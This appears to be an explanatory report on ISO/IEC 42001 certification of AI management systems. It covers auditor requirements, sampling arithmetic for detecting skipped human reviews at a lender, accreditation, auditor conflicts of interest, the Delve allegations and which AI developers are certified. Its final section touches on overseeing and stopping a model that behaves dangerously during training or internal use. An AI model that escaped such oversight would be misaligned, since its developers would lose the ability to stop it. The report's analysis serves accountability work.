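The certification body must suspend a certificate if the management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, or if the lender won't allow audits at the required frequency. A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid, usually for no more than six months. If the lender still hasn't resolved the problem, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope. It might therefore remove credit scoring from the certificate of a lender whose credit reviews have collapsed,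 but leave the lender's customer-service chatbot certified.

Anyone can ask the certification body whether a certificate is still valid, but the audit report goes to the certified company, and the certification body treats its contents as confidential. A buyer can't tell from the certificate whether the auditor found nothing wrong or accepted plans to correct a dozen minor nonconformities.

Accounts published by auditors don't show how often they find reviewers skipping checks, or whether they look for this. Sigman's article, subtitled "Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework", describes the certification process and how to prepare for it, but reports no nonconformity from any ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

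### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors and certificates

ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit team to be competent in the client's technical area. That area can be a field of AI such as natural language processing, an application such as fraud detection, or a combination of the two. A team that knows medical imaging would not automatically qualify to audit Lender A.

Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection and at least one year related to AI systems. Each also needs 24 hours of training that includes AI management system audits, and must recently have spent at least ten days auditing or completed at least three management-system audits. Each must know the typical processes and risks of the client's business sector. As a group, the audit team must know all the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 and how organisations implement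 them.

The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system. If Lender A's complaints file suggested that it was refusing creditworthy applicants, the team should be able to trace the problem to the officers' reviews and ask why the officers had missed these cases. Of the competence requirements, this one bears most directly on oversight. The required knowledge does not include human oversight itself, and an auditor could easily work with AI systems for a year without learning how people behave when they check a machine's recommendations.

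Audit team leaders normally need supervised experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027 at the latest, three ISO/IEC 27001 audits are accepted instead. This transition rule is understandable for such a new standard, but some current team leaders may have learned the job on information security audits.

The certificate names the lender, the sites and activities in scope, the standard, the expiry date and the certification body. ISO/IEC 42006 adds the version of the statement of applicability that the auditor used and a notice that the certificate does not authorise the lender to label products, processes or services. ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025), written by a certification body for its clients, recommends that the scope also state the organisation's role, for example as a developer or user of AI.

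A buyer who wants to see which controls the lender has committed to can use the version number to ask for the exact statement of applicability that the auditor used.

### Audit days for one lender

The time available limits how much an auditor can check. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) tells certification bodies to calculate this time using Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006. According to a marked-up final draft of that standard, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), the calculation starts from the number of people under the organisation's control who are involved in AI life-cycle processes. The figures below come from *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a page by the audit firm Sensiba, which attributes them to ISO/IEC 42006.

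| People in AI-related work | Auditor days: AI user | AI developer or provider | AI producer | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 16–25 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| 26–45 | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| 126–175 | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17.5 |

Sensiba counts people who spend part of their time on AI as fractions of a full-time employee. Suppose Lender A has 40 credit officers who each spend half their time on AI-scored applications, and ten other people who run or manage the system full-time. The headcount is 40 × 0.5 + 10 = 30. Lender A bought its scoring system and only uses it, so the starting figure is 6 auditor days. If it also developed AI systems, it would have several roles, and the starting figure would be 11.5 days.

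Surveillance audits take a third as long as the initial audit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Each one would take two days at Lender A, so auditors would spend ten days on the lender in total between its application and its renewal audit.

The first six days have to cover every clause of the standard, all the controls the lender has chosen and every AI system in scope, as well as report writing and team discussion. An auditor who spent four hours on the refusal reviews, at ten minutes per file, would get through 24 files. Sixty files would take her ten hours, or about a fifth of the whole audit.

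Headcount can be a misleading measure of how much oversight there is to check. If Lender A cut its officers from 40 to 20 and kept the same number of applications, each officer would have twice as many files to review. The starting figure for audit time would fall to 4.5 days, so the auditor would have less time even though the heavier workload made poor reviews more likely. Certification bodies adjust the starting figure, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to consider the client's complexity and risks, so the adjustment might restore the lost time.

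### What a random sample can detect

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires "appropriate sampling" but sets no sample size. It also requires auditors to tell the client, at the closing meeting and in the report, that they examined only a sample.

Suppose officers skip 5% of the reviews they should carry out, and the auditor picks 20 refusals at random from a large number. Each one has a 95% chance of having a review behind it, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

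P(no skipped review in the sample) = 0.95^20 ≈ 36%

With 60 refusals, the chance is 0.95^60, or about 5%. The same calculation works for other rates.

| Share of reviews skipped | Chance that 20 records show none | Chance that 60 records show none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 36% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 1% | Under 0.01% |

An auditor who checks 20 records will almost certainly notice if a fifth of the reviews are missing, but she will probably not notice if 1% are missing, even if she checks 60. Whether 1% matters depends on the volume. At a lender with 12,000 recommended refusals a year, 1% is 120 applicants whose refusals nobody reviewed.

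The likelihood ratio measures how much a clean sample should persuade her. A lender that never skips a review will always produce a clean sample, while one that skips 5% of reviews will produce a clean sample of 20 about 36% of the time. The ratio is 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8. If she initially thought the two kinds of lender equally likely, she should be about 74% confident that this lender never skips a review. With 60 clean records, the ratio is about 22 and her confidence should be about 96%.

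The buyer can't tell from the certificate whether the auditor found skipped reviews, because the lender could have obtained the same certificate after the certification body accepted a plan to deal with them. The certificate also doesn't show how many records the auditor sampled.

### When the sample is not random

The calculation assumes that every refusal is equally likely to be sampled. This assumption can fail in several ways, some of which involve no intent to deceive.

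If the auditor samples from the log of completed reviews, she will never find a skipped one, because a skipped review leaves no entry. She has to start from the refusal letters and check whether each refusal was reviewed.

If the lender chooses the records, the sample is very weak evidence. A lender that skipped 600 of its 12,000 reviews still has 11,400 complete ones and can easily find 20 to show. The chance of a clean sample is then 100% whatever the skip rate, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the auditor learns only that the lender can produce 20 complete records. If the lender picks ten records and the auditor picks the other ten at random, the chance of a clean sample is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

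Advance notice has a similar effect. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certification body agrees the audit dates with the client and names the auditors in time for the client to object to any of them. Officers who know that the auditor is coming in June may skip nothing in May. If she looks only at recent files, she will find them all in order, even if 5% of the year's files are not. After stage 1, a lender knows what types of record the auditor will want and could fill in missing ones, although the computer system may show when the entries were made. The standard provides for short-notice or unannounced audits to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up suspensions, but not as the normal way to run an audit.

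Lapses can also cluster. Suppose the lender has ten branches of equal size, and one skips half its reviews while the others skip none, so 5% are skipped overall. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows auditors to visit a sample of sites that do the same work. An auditor who picks two branches at random and draws 30 records at each has an 80% chance of missing the bad branch and seeing no skipped reviews. If the skipped reviews were spread evenly across branches, her chance of seeing none in 60 records would be 5%.

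### What auditors can do about it

A good auditor chooses files deliberately, so in some respects she can do better than the arithmetic above implies. If she suspects that officers skipped reviews in December, she can draw all 20 of her records from that month. If officers skipped 20% of that month's reviews, she has only a 1% chance of missing the problem. She can also look for patterns, such as long runs of reviews with the same time stamp or an officer who never disagrees with the score. When she finds a missing review, she can ask why it is missing, and the answer may lead her to others.

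Repeat visits add evidence as well. If the auditor draws 20 fresh records at random at the initial audit and at each of the two surveillance audits, she will have seen 60 by the time of renewal, and she has only about a 5% chance of missing a steady 5% skip rate. However, a surveillance audit may not look at credit reviews. If each one has a 50% chance of including them, the chance that the skipping goes unnoticed over the whole cycle is about 17%, still well below the 36% for the initial audit alone.

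These replies are convincing where the problem is too few records. They help less with advance notice, because the lender also knows the dates of the surveillance audits, and an officer who is careful before one visit can be careful before the next. The auditor could mostly solve this by taking records from the whole period since the last audit, unless the lender has filled in missing records. A buyer can't see whether the auditor did this.

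### What a complete record shows

Officers at Lender B can't reverse any of its 12,000 refusals. An auditor who checked them all would find a signature on each one. Her check would have no sampling error, but it would give her no evidence that anybody could have stopped a wrongful refusal.

A review record shows that somebody entered a review in the system and, if time stamps and interviews confirm it, that an officer opened the file. It doesn't show whether the officer had enough information to spot a mistake, or would have spotted one. Most records an auditor sees will look the same either way, because when a recommendation is correct, an officer who would have caught a mistake leaves the same entry as one who agrees with everything.

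The number of reversals is more informative, but it is hard to interpret alone. If Lender A's officers reversed none of 12,000 recommended refusals, the scoring system might be extremely accurate, or the officers might be accepting every recommendation without checking it. If 1% of the recommendations were wrong, the officers missed all 120 errors, but the auditor has no independent way of knowing the error rate.

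In stage 2, the auditor has to determine whether the lender has achieved its objectives, not just count signatures. She can also ask an officer to demonstrate the override. At Lender A, she would review the regular checks on how many wrongful refusals the officers catch, and could ask how the lender established which refusals were wrong. If those checks were poorly designed, or if the catch rate had dropped and nobody had acted, she would have grounds for a nonconformity.

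At Lender B the same auditor would quickly discover that the override is off, but that alone is not a nonconformity. ISO/IEC 42006 helps her somewhat, because it requires the audit to ensure that the lender has identified the necessary controls. She would still have to challenge the lender's own risk assessment, and she would have perhaps a few hours of a six-day audit to do it.

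## Who accredits the auditors and who pays them

An auditor who suspects that Lender B's risk assessment is too lenient needs enough expertise to see the problem and an employer that will tolerate an unhappy client. Accreditation bodies exist to check both. They can judge well whether a certification body has qualified people and sensible procedures, but they see very little of its ordinary audits and don't change who pays for them. The lender chooses and pays its own auditor, and evidence from other kinds of auditing suggests that this can badly distort what auditors report.

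### The chain above the certificate

An accreditation body checks that Lender A's certification body follows ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, which covers their impartiality, the competence of their assessors, and how they grant, monitor and withdraw accreditation.

Accreditation bodies assess each other, since nobody accredits them. A team drawn from several of them visits a candidate, examines its records and watches its assessors at work. A candidate that passes can sign a recognition arrangement, under which the other signatories treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own. A buyer in Singapore can then, in principle, rely on a certification body accredited by the Dutch accreditation body.

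The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) used to run these arrangements for certification bodies, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran them for laboratories and inspection bodies. According to ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body, the two decided to merge in October 2019 and legally established the new organisation in October 2024. The new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, began full operations on 1 January 2026 with its own recognition arrangement (Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, 2026). IAF ceased operations that day, according to a notice on its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). ENAC counts 156 accreditation bodies among the first members.

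Existing accreditations carry over. The Singapore Accreditation Council (SAC) says the old IAF and ILAC marks stay valid during the transition, so a certificate isn't suspect just because it still shows an IAF mark.

It is less clear whether the arrangement covers ISO/IEC 42001 by name. Under IAF, an accreditation body could be recognized for management-system certification in general, under ISO/IEC 17021-1, and separately for particular standards such as ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 27001. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) describes accredited certificates to clients as "widely recognized across global markets". General recognition partly supports this claim, because it means that other accreditation bodies have examined how a signatory assesses management-system certifiers, but they may never have examined how it assesses auditors of AI management systems. A buyer who needs a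 certificate to count abroad can ask the accreditation body whether its recognition extends to ISO/IEC 42001.

### What an accreditation body can see

An accreditation body reviews a certification body's policies and procedures, including its audit methods and the competence of its audit teams, and carries out a witness audit. Sigman, whose own firm went through this process, writes that the accreditation body repeats it every year.

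In a witness audit, an assessor from the accreditation body watches the certification body audit a real client, in order to judge the auditor rather than the client. At Lender A, the assessor would watch the auditor pick out refusal letters, look for the matching reviews and question the credit officers. The assessor should object if the auditor accepted 20 files that the lender had chosen, or found a month without reviews and graded it as minor.

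Witnessing an audit is a fairly direct test of whether the auditor knows her job, but a poor test of how she behaves unobserved, because she and her employer both know the assessor is in the room. It also covers very few audits. If a certification body has 200 clients and its accreditation body witnesses two audits a year, an outsider can examine the audits of the other 198 clients only through the file, which contains what the auditor chose to write down.

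ISO/IEC 42001 limits what an assessor can object to. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that the Standards Council of Canada learned from trial assessments that the standard is intentionally general. The Council thinks that in higher-risk settings the standard should be paired with a sector scheme that adds testable criteria and sampling rules, as already happens in forestry and food safety. Sartoretto expects this to reduce differences in interpretation and make witnessing sharper.

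In credit scoring, for example, an assessor can see whether the auditor asked how Lender A measures its catch rate, but has no criterion for how high that rate should be. An auditor who recommends certifying Lender B may have applied the standard correctly, and then the assessor has nothing to correct.

Accreditation bodies can also miss much cruder failures. Gulf News' *DAC withdraws accreditation, leaving fate of nearly 1,500 certificates hanging in balance* reports that two undercover journalists in Dubai posed as directors of a fictitious electrical firm and bought it an ISO 9001 certificate from a certification body accredited by the Dubai Accreditation Centre. The Centre investigated only after the story came out, when the certification body already had nearly 1,500 certificates in circulation. The Centre withdrew the accreditation within three months.

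Public lists of sanctions don't show much about how often accreditation bodies find such problems themselves. Most of the latest entries on ANAB's list of suspended accreditations give the reason as "voluntary", and a few give it as "financial". Its list of withdrawals is similar but also includes a few acquisitions. These certifiers may simply have left the business, but a certifier that expected to lose its accreditation could also give it up voluntarily, and its entry would look the same.

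### How accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 began

ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, a month after ISO and IEC published the standard, and 15 certification bodies had applied before it had accredited any. Other accreditation bodies started with pilots. RvA's *Pilot for accreditation of certification of AI management systems under ISO 42001* (2024) announced a trial, including witness audits, with three certification bodies. In 2025, UKAS in Britain had a first group of seven certification bodies nearing completion and 12 more working on their applications. SAC's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) gives 17 February 2025 as the starting date in Singapore.

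Most of the known dates come from the certification bodies' own announcements (Schellman, 2024; BSI, 2024, 2025). The source for Italy is a committee decision, Accredia's *Delibera del Comitato Settoriale di Accreditamento Certificazione e Ispezione* (2026).

| Accreditation body | Earliest dated accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body |
|---|---|---|
| ANAB (US) | Announced 24 September 2024 | Schellman |
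| RvA (Netherlands) | Announced 9 December 2024 | BSI |
| UKAS (UK) | Announced 17 November 2025 | BSI |
| Accredia (Italy) | Decided 28 January 2026 | ACM Cert |

Schellman and BSI describe themselves as the first certifiers accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by ANAB and UKAS respectively. The other two rows are less certain. DNV, a Norwegian certification company, also holds accreditation from RvA but gives no date for it. CSQA, an Italian certification body, says it issued the first certificate under Accredia's accreditation, to SMI Group, but also gives no date. Accredia set out its rules for accrediting ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers in its *Circolare tecnica DC N° 08/2026* (2026), three weeks after the ACM Cert decision.

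Some certification bodies issued certificates before they were accredited. BSI certified KPMG Australia in November 2024 and announced its own accreditation a month later. A-LIGN, an American audit firm, issued its first certificate to the AI video company Synthesia in September 2024. It announced its accreditation by ANAB in October, adding that Synthesia and A-LIGN's other customers would now have accredited certification.

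Issuing certificates before the auditor is accredited is partly unavoidable, because an accreditation body must witness a real audit before it can accredit anyone. An early certificate is therefore not a sign of a bad auditor. But when a certificate gains accredited status later, a buyer may reasonably wonder whether the accreditation body looked at that audit or a different one.

A bigger concern is that the earliest accreditations predate ISO/IEC 42006, so accreditation bodies had to decide for themselves what an AI auditor should know. The Standards Council of Canada used a draft of that standard to accredit its first certification body, MHM Advisory, which then had to move to the final requirements. ANAB now lists the published edition among its requirements. Certificates from late 2024 can still be valid, although their later surveillance audits may have followed the new rules.

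### Unaccredited certificates and how to check one

Because accreditation is voluntary, some ISO/IEC 42001 certificates come from companies that no outside body has assessed. Sigman recalls an organisation that, before the final draft of the standard had come out, claimed to be the first to hold a certificate.

BSI has warned of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors. In Sartoretto's article, a principal at MHM Advisory warns against cheap certificates without accreditation. Both companies sell accredited certification, so they stand to gain from this warning. But they're right that if nobody has assessed the certifier, a buyer has only the certifier's word that its auditors are competent and independent.

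A buyer who receives a certificate from Lender A can check most of this without the lender's help:

1. Find the names of the certification body and the accreditation body on the certificate. If there is no accreditation body, the certificate is probably unaccredited.
2. Look up the certification body in the accreditation body's own directory, under ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB's directory can be filtered by standard. A company with accreditation for ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't automatically have it for AI.
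3. Check that the accreditation body has signed the international recognition arrangement. Anyone willing to sell worthless certificates could also set up an accreditation body to endorse them.
4. Search the accreditation body's lists of suspensions, withdrawals and misuse. IAS's *False Claims of Accreditation*, from the US-based International Accreditation Service, has an entry from August 2026 about an organisation in Saudi Arabia that kept using the IAS mark while suspended.
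5. Ask the certification body whether the certificate is still valid and what it covers.

The second step is the most likely to catch an honest misunderstanding. A certifier's website may show an accreditation mark the certifier earned for a different standard, and a buyer who checks only for the mark won't notice.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Lender A asks several certification bodies for quotes, picks one and pays it for the initial audit, the surveillance audits and the renewal. The lender can go elsewhere next time if the auditor is strict, but has no reason to complain if she is lenient. The buyers who rely on the certificate can't see what she overlooked. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists a certification body's income from its clients as a potential threat to its impartiality.

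Certification bodies in turn pay the accreditation bodies that assess them. The three participants in RvA's pilot shared the development costs equally, and RvA set a contribution of €1,750 for each certification body that joined in the following two years. Certifiers may also have a choice of accreditation body. ANAB records that DNV's American arm applied for ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in February 2024 and withdrew in November, listing the reason only as "voluntary". DNV has its accreditation from RvA instead. The withdrawal could have many ordinary reasons, but a certifier that found one accreditation body too demanding could try another in the same way. Within the EU, Regulation 765/2008 restricts this by limiting each member state to a single national accreditation body and barring these bodies from competing with one another.

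ISO/IEC 42006 deals with a different conflict of interest, that of an auditor who checks her own firm's work. The final draft from ISO (2025) bars a certification body from consulting for its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. The body also may not recommend specific solutions to these clients or carry out their internal audits, even if the audits are called "inspections" or "assessments". It can still teach public courses that contain only generic information, and it can visit a client beforehand to settle the scope and see whether the client is ready.

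So the company that certifies Lender A can't have designed its refusal reviews. The rule is useful because an auditor would find it awkward to criticise a procedure that a colleague had sold to the client. The draft also requires certification bodies to have insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' turnover, which gives them some reason to care about failures. But the lender still selects the auditor and pays her employer.

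The best evidence on what this does to audits comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants. Normally, each plant hired and paid an auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator. The researchers left about half the plants under this system. For the rest, they:

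- assigned auditors to plants at random;
- paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool;
- had technicians repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, tied part of the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the normal system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

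These figures suggest that a clean report was weak evidence of compliance. If the auditors never failed a plant that complied, then of every 100 plants, 41 complied and passed, 52 broke the limit and passed, and 7 broke the limit and failed. Since 88% of the violating plants passed, a compliant plant was only about 1.1 times as likely to pass as a violating one (the likelihood ratio). A clean report therefore raised the probability that a plant complied from 41% to roughly 44%. If the 80% reduction in false passes applied equally to particulates, about 18% of the violating plants would have passed under the new system. The likelihood ratio would then have been about 5.7, and a clean report would have raised the probability from 41% to about 80%.

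Applying these numbers to ISO/IEC 42001 would be a mistake. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of payment. Accreditation bodies also oversee certification bodies, and large certification bodies have a reputation to protect in many countries.

In another respect, AI certification looks more vulnerable to client pressure than pollution auditing. A pollution auditor compares a measurement with a limit, and anyone with the right equipment can repeat the measurement. An auditor who accepts Lender B's claim that wrongful refusals are a moderate risk has made a judgement, and even a sceptical reviewer would struggle to show that she made it to please the client.

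The repeat measurements in Gujarat also differ from a witness audit because the auditors didn't know which readings the technicians would check, so they had reason to be careful with all of them. An accreditation body could do something similar by visiting Lender A a few weeks after the audit, drawing its own sample of refusals and comparing the results. This would cost more than sitting in on an audit, and the lender would have to agree to it, but it would test the audits that nobody witnessed.

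Similar evidence about payment comes from audits of working conditions in factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when it was all male.

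The study was observational, and buyers may be more willing to pay for an audit when they already suspect a factory. Still, its finding on payment fits the Gujarat result, and some of its other findings are relevant to AI certification. Lender A may see the same auditor at every surveillance visit, and many auditors are new to ISO/IEC 42001. A large customer that depends on Lender A's credit decisions could address several of these problems by commissioning its own audit.

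### The Delve allegations

A 2026 dispute over the start-up Delve raised the possibility that an auditor might barely look at the evidence. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits, and according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, it said in January that it had over 1,000 customers. The allegations concern its help with ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 (a security report that American accountancy firms issue) and two personal data laws, HIPAA for US health records and the GDPR in the EU. The accusers had no access to Delve's material for other standards, so the dispute is not directly about ISO/IEC 42001.

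In March, an anonymous former client of Delve alleged in the article *Delve* that the company supplied fabricated evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them (DeepDelver, 2026). According to the article, clients could accept ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, a list of ten default risks and records of three simulated security incidents, and this process left them in breach of HIPAA and the GDPR. DeepDelver also alleged that more than 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months went through one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, which approved whatever they received. DeepDelver reports being quoted under $2,000 for ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 audits together. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* states that 493 of the 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and contained the same typing error.

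Delve's founders denied the accusation in a video on 3 April, blaming "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). They said the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots and data taken out of context. Development Corporate, a business blog that sides with the accuser, reports that Delve says it provides templates to auditors and does not generate their reports. The blog also reports that Accorp denied any affiliation with Delve.

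Much less has been established. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways". WeMoral mentions a class action. Neither proves fraud. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) discusses what would follow if the allegations were accurate.

DeepDelver's account of the ready-made forms is the strongest part of the article because it is first-hand and unflattering to the author, whose own company adopted the minutes of a meeting it never held. The claims about what the auditors did rely more on leaked documents and on inferences from company records. Some of those inferences are weak. For instance, the article emphasizes that the audit firms operate from India, but their location doesn't indicate the quality of their work.

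If the allegations are true, accreditation could not have caught the problem in the SOC 2 reports, because accountancy firms issue those outside the accreditation chain. For ISO/IEC 27001, it would have depended on which files an assessor opened. Invented board minutes can look normal in one client's file, but identical minutes in two clients' files would be hard to explain, and an accreditation assessor is one of the few outsiders who can compare files from different clients. A witness audit would probably have been less useful, because an auditor who normally approves everything can behave properly for a day while being observed.

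Checking only for a recognised accreditation body would not have ruled out every firm in the story, either. DeepDelver reports that Delve turned to another certification body, Glocert, after the leak, and calls Glocert a front for an Indian certificate mill. Glocert's British company held accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 from IAS (2024). IAS signed the new international arrangement at its launch, according to its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unites International Bodies and Builds Worldwide Trust* (2026). DeepDelver cites company filings that list the same British company as dormant for four years. This doesn't show that Glocert issued a false certificate, and another company in the group may have done the audits.

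Invented evidence can also mislead an honest auditor. DeepDelver describes another audit firm that wrote its own tests and conclusions for a Delve client but apparently accepted the same stock minutes. An auditor at Lender A could likewise be given invented minutes of a management review that supposedly discussed wrongful refusals. To check them, she could separately ask two of the listed attendees what they had decided.

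## Which AI developers are certified and what their certificates cover

Amazon, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all report holding ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for at least some of their AI work. Most of what they have published about what the certificates cover concerns products they sell. This information gives little reason to assume that an auditor looked at how people oversee a model during training, or in the weeks when only the developer's staff can use it.

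### How many organisations hold a certificate

The total number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is uncertain. ISO surveys management-system certificates, but GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024*, a summary of that year's results, does not include ISO/IEC 42001 among the 16 standards it lists. At least two companies, Synthesia and Amazon, had certificates by the end of 2024.

A company claimed in an October 2026 press release that there were fewer than 400 certificate holders. This is weak evidence, since companies like their certificates to look rare, but the figure is possible. ANAB had 15 early applicants for accreditation, and UKAS had 19 certification bodies at various stages of the process in 2025. Thirty certifiers would account for 360 certificates if they had 12 clients each, or 1,500 if they had 50 each.

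Either number is far smaller than the totals for older standards. GlobalSTD reports 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and 1,474,118 for ISO 9001. There would be one ISO/IEC 42001 holder for about every 240 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates if the total were 400, or one for every 64 if it were 1,500.

The survey figures are not very reliable either. They show ISO 9001 certificates growing by 76% in one year and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates by 104%, which is hard to believe for standards this old. Mesopartner points out that important certification bodies drop in and out of the survey, which makes the years hard to compare. China accounts for 651,851 of the ISO 9001 certificates in the 2024 count, slightly more than the total increase of 636,140. If most Chinese certifiers didn't report in 2023, that alone could explain the increase.

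Counts of certificates also differ from counts of organisations. One certificate can cover many sites, and one company can hold several certificates.

Most organisations that use AI have no certificate, so a buyer learns almost nothing when a lender lacks one. But CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, names six of the largest developers as certified: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. Because all six are certified, a buyer choosing among them has to compare what their certificates cover.

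### What the main developers have announced

*AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* (Patil) describes AWS as the first major cloud provider to announce an accredited certificate, in November 2024. Google (2024) announced one for its Gemini app on 6 December, and *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced one for Google Cloud on 18 December. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025.

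Microsoft has announced at least two certifications. Its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, first received one in March 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. Another covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that gives customers access to models from OpenAI and others. Microsoft names Mastermind as the certification body for both.

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page describes the scope of its management system but gives no date. StackPosture's *OpenAI*, which tracks the company's security credentials, had recorded the certification by 10 June 2026.

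| Developer | Date | Certification body | Accreditation | Scope, as the developer describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | November 2024 | Schellman | ANAB | At first Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Google | December 2024 | Not named in the Google Cloud announcement | Accredited, body not named | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | Schellman | ANAB | "our AI management system" |
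| Microsoft (office assistant) | March 2025 | Mastermind | IAS | Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat service, with Copilot Studio added later |
| Microsoft (cloud) | No date given | Mastermind | IAS | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
| OpenAI | By June 2026 | Not named on its security page | Not named | Consumer and business AI products and models, as AI producer and AI provider |
| Meta | No known certificate | – | – | – |

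The last column quotes or closely paraphrases the developers, but the certificate itself is authoritative. Customers can look for it in Anthropic's Trust Center, Microsoft's Service Trust Portal or AWS Artifact, Amazon's store of compliance documents. Google's ISO/IEC 42001 page refers customers to the certificate database that IAF set up.

Of the certified developers, OpenAI gives the fullest description of its scope and the least information about its audit. Its security page shows an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO certificates but not this one, although StackPosture reports having confirmed it on the portal. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which lists audit coverage by product, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI hasn't updated every page, but a buyer still has to identify OpenAI's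 certifier before looking it up in an accreditation directory.

TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, a set of vendor profiles, records "No / not disclosed" for Meta, which could mean that Meta has no certificate or that it hasn't published one. CEPA's list omits Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers, but CEPA doesn't present the list as complete, so any of these developers may still be certified.

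### How to read a scope statement

A certificate's scope is typically a sentence or two followed by a list. A-LIGN (2025) issued a certificate to Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work. It covers the management system supporting all the AI-based products, platforms and solutions the company delivers to customers. The list includes products built on AI agents, the company's own models, and models it gets through Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

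A buyer can tell from this wording that the agent products are in scope. But the wording is based on what customers receive, so an AI tool used only by the company's recruiters would probably be out of scope.

A certificate's formal scope can also be much narrower than a headline suggests. The certification body EY CertifyPoint (2026) limits Google's ISO 9001 certificate, which is about quality and not AI, to software development, deployment and customer support for enterprise customers of Google Cloud Platform and Google Workspace. Someone who heard only that "Google is ISO 9001 certified" might well assume that the certificate covered its search engine.

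Amazon's case shows how easily a reader can pick up the wrong scope. Its original certificate covered four services:

- Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several companies;
- Q Business, an assistant for office workers;
- Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents;
- Transcribe, which turns speech into text.

For a full list of certified services, Patil refers readers to AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified* page. It lists well over a hundred services, including Rekognition, which analyses images and faces, and SageMaker AI, which customers use to build and train models. But the page covers other standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001, and does not mention ISO/IEC 42001. A reader who follows the link could easily conclude that an auditor had examined how Amazon manages the risks of face recognition. Amazon's ISO/IEC 42001 page is a better guide because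 it refers customers to the certificate for the services in scope.

Anthropic's announcement refers to "our AI management system", which could cover the whole company or one part of it. Anthropic lists the certificate in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, and sends users of its consumer products to a different article. This suggests that the certificate covers only commercial products but doesn't prove it, since a help article for business customers would list the certificate either way. Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an entry for the certificate, dated 21 October 2025, but doesn't state the certificate's scope.

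### Training, internal use and the ability to stop a model

Suppose a developer trains a model for three months, uses it internally for two months to write the company's software, and then sells access to it. During training, someone needs the authority to stop the run if the model starts to behave dangerously. During internal use, someone needs to watch what the model does on the company's systems. After release, someone needs to be able to withdraw it from customers. A certificate that covers only the commercial service might include only the last of these.

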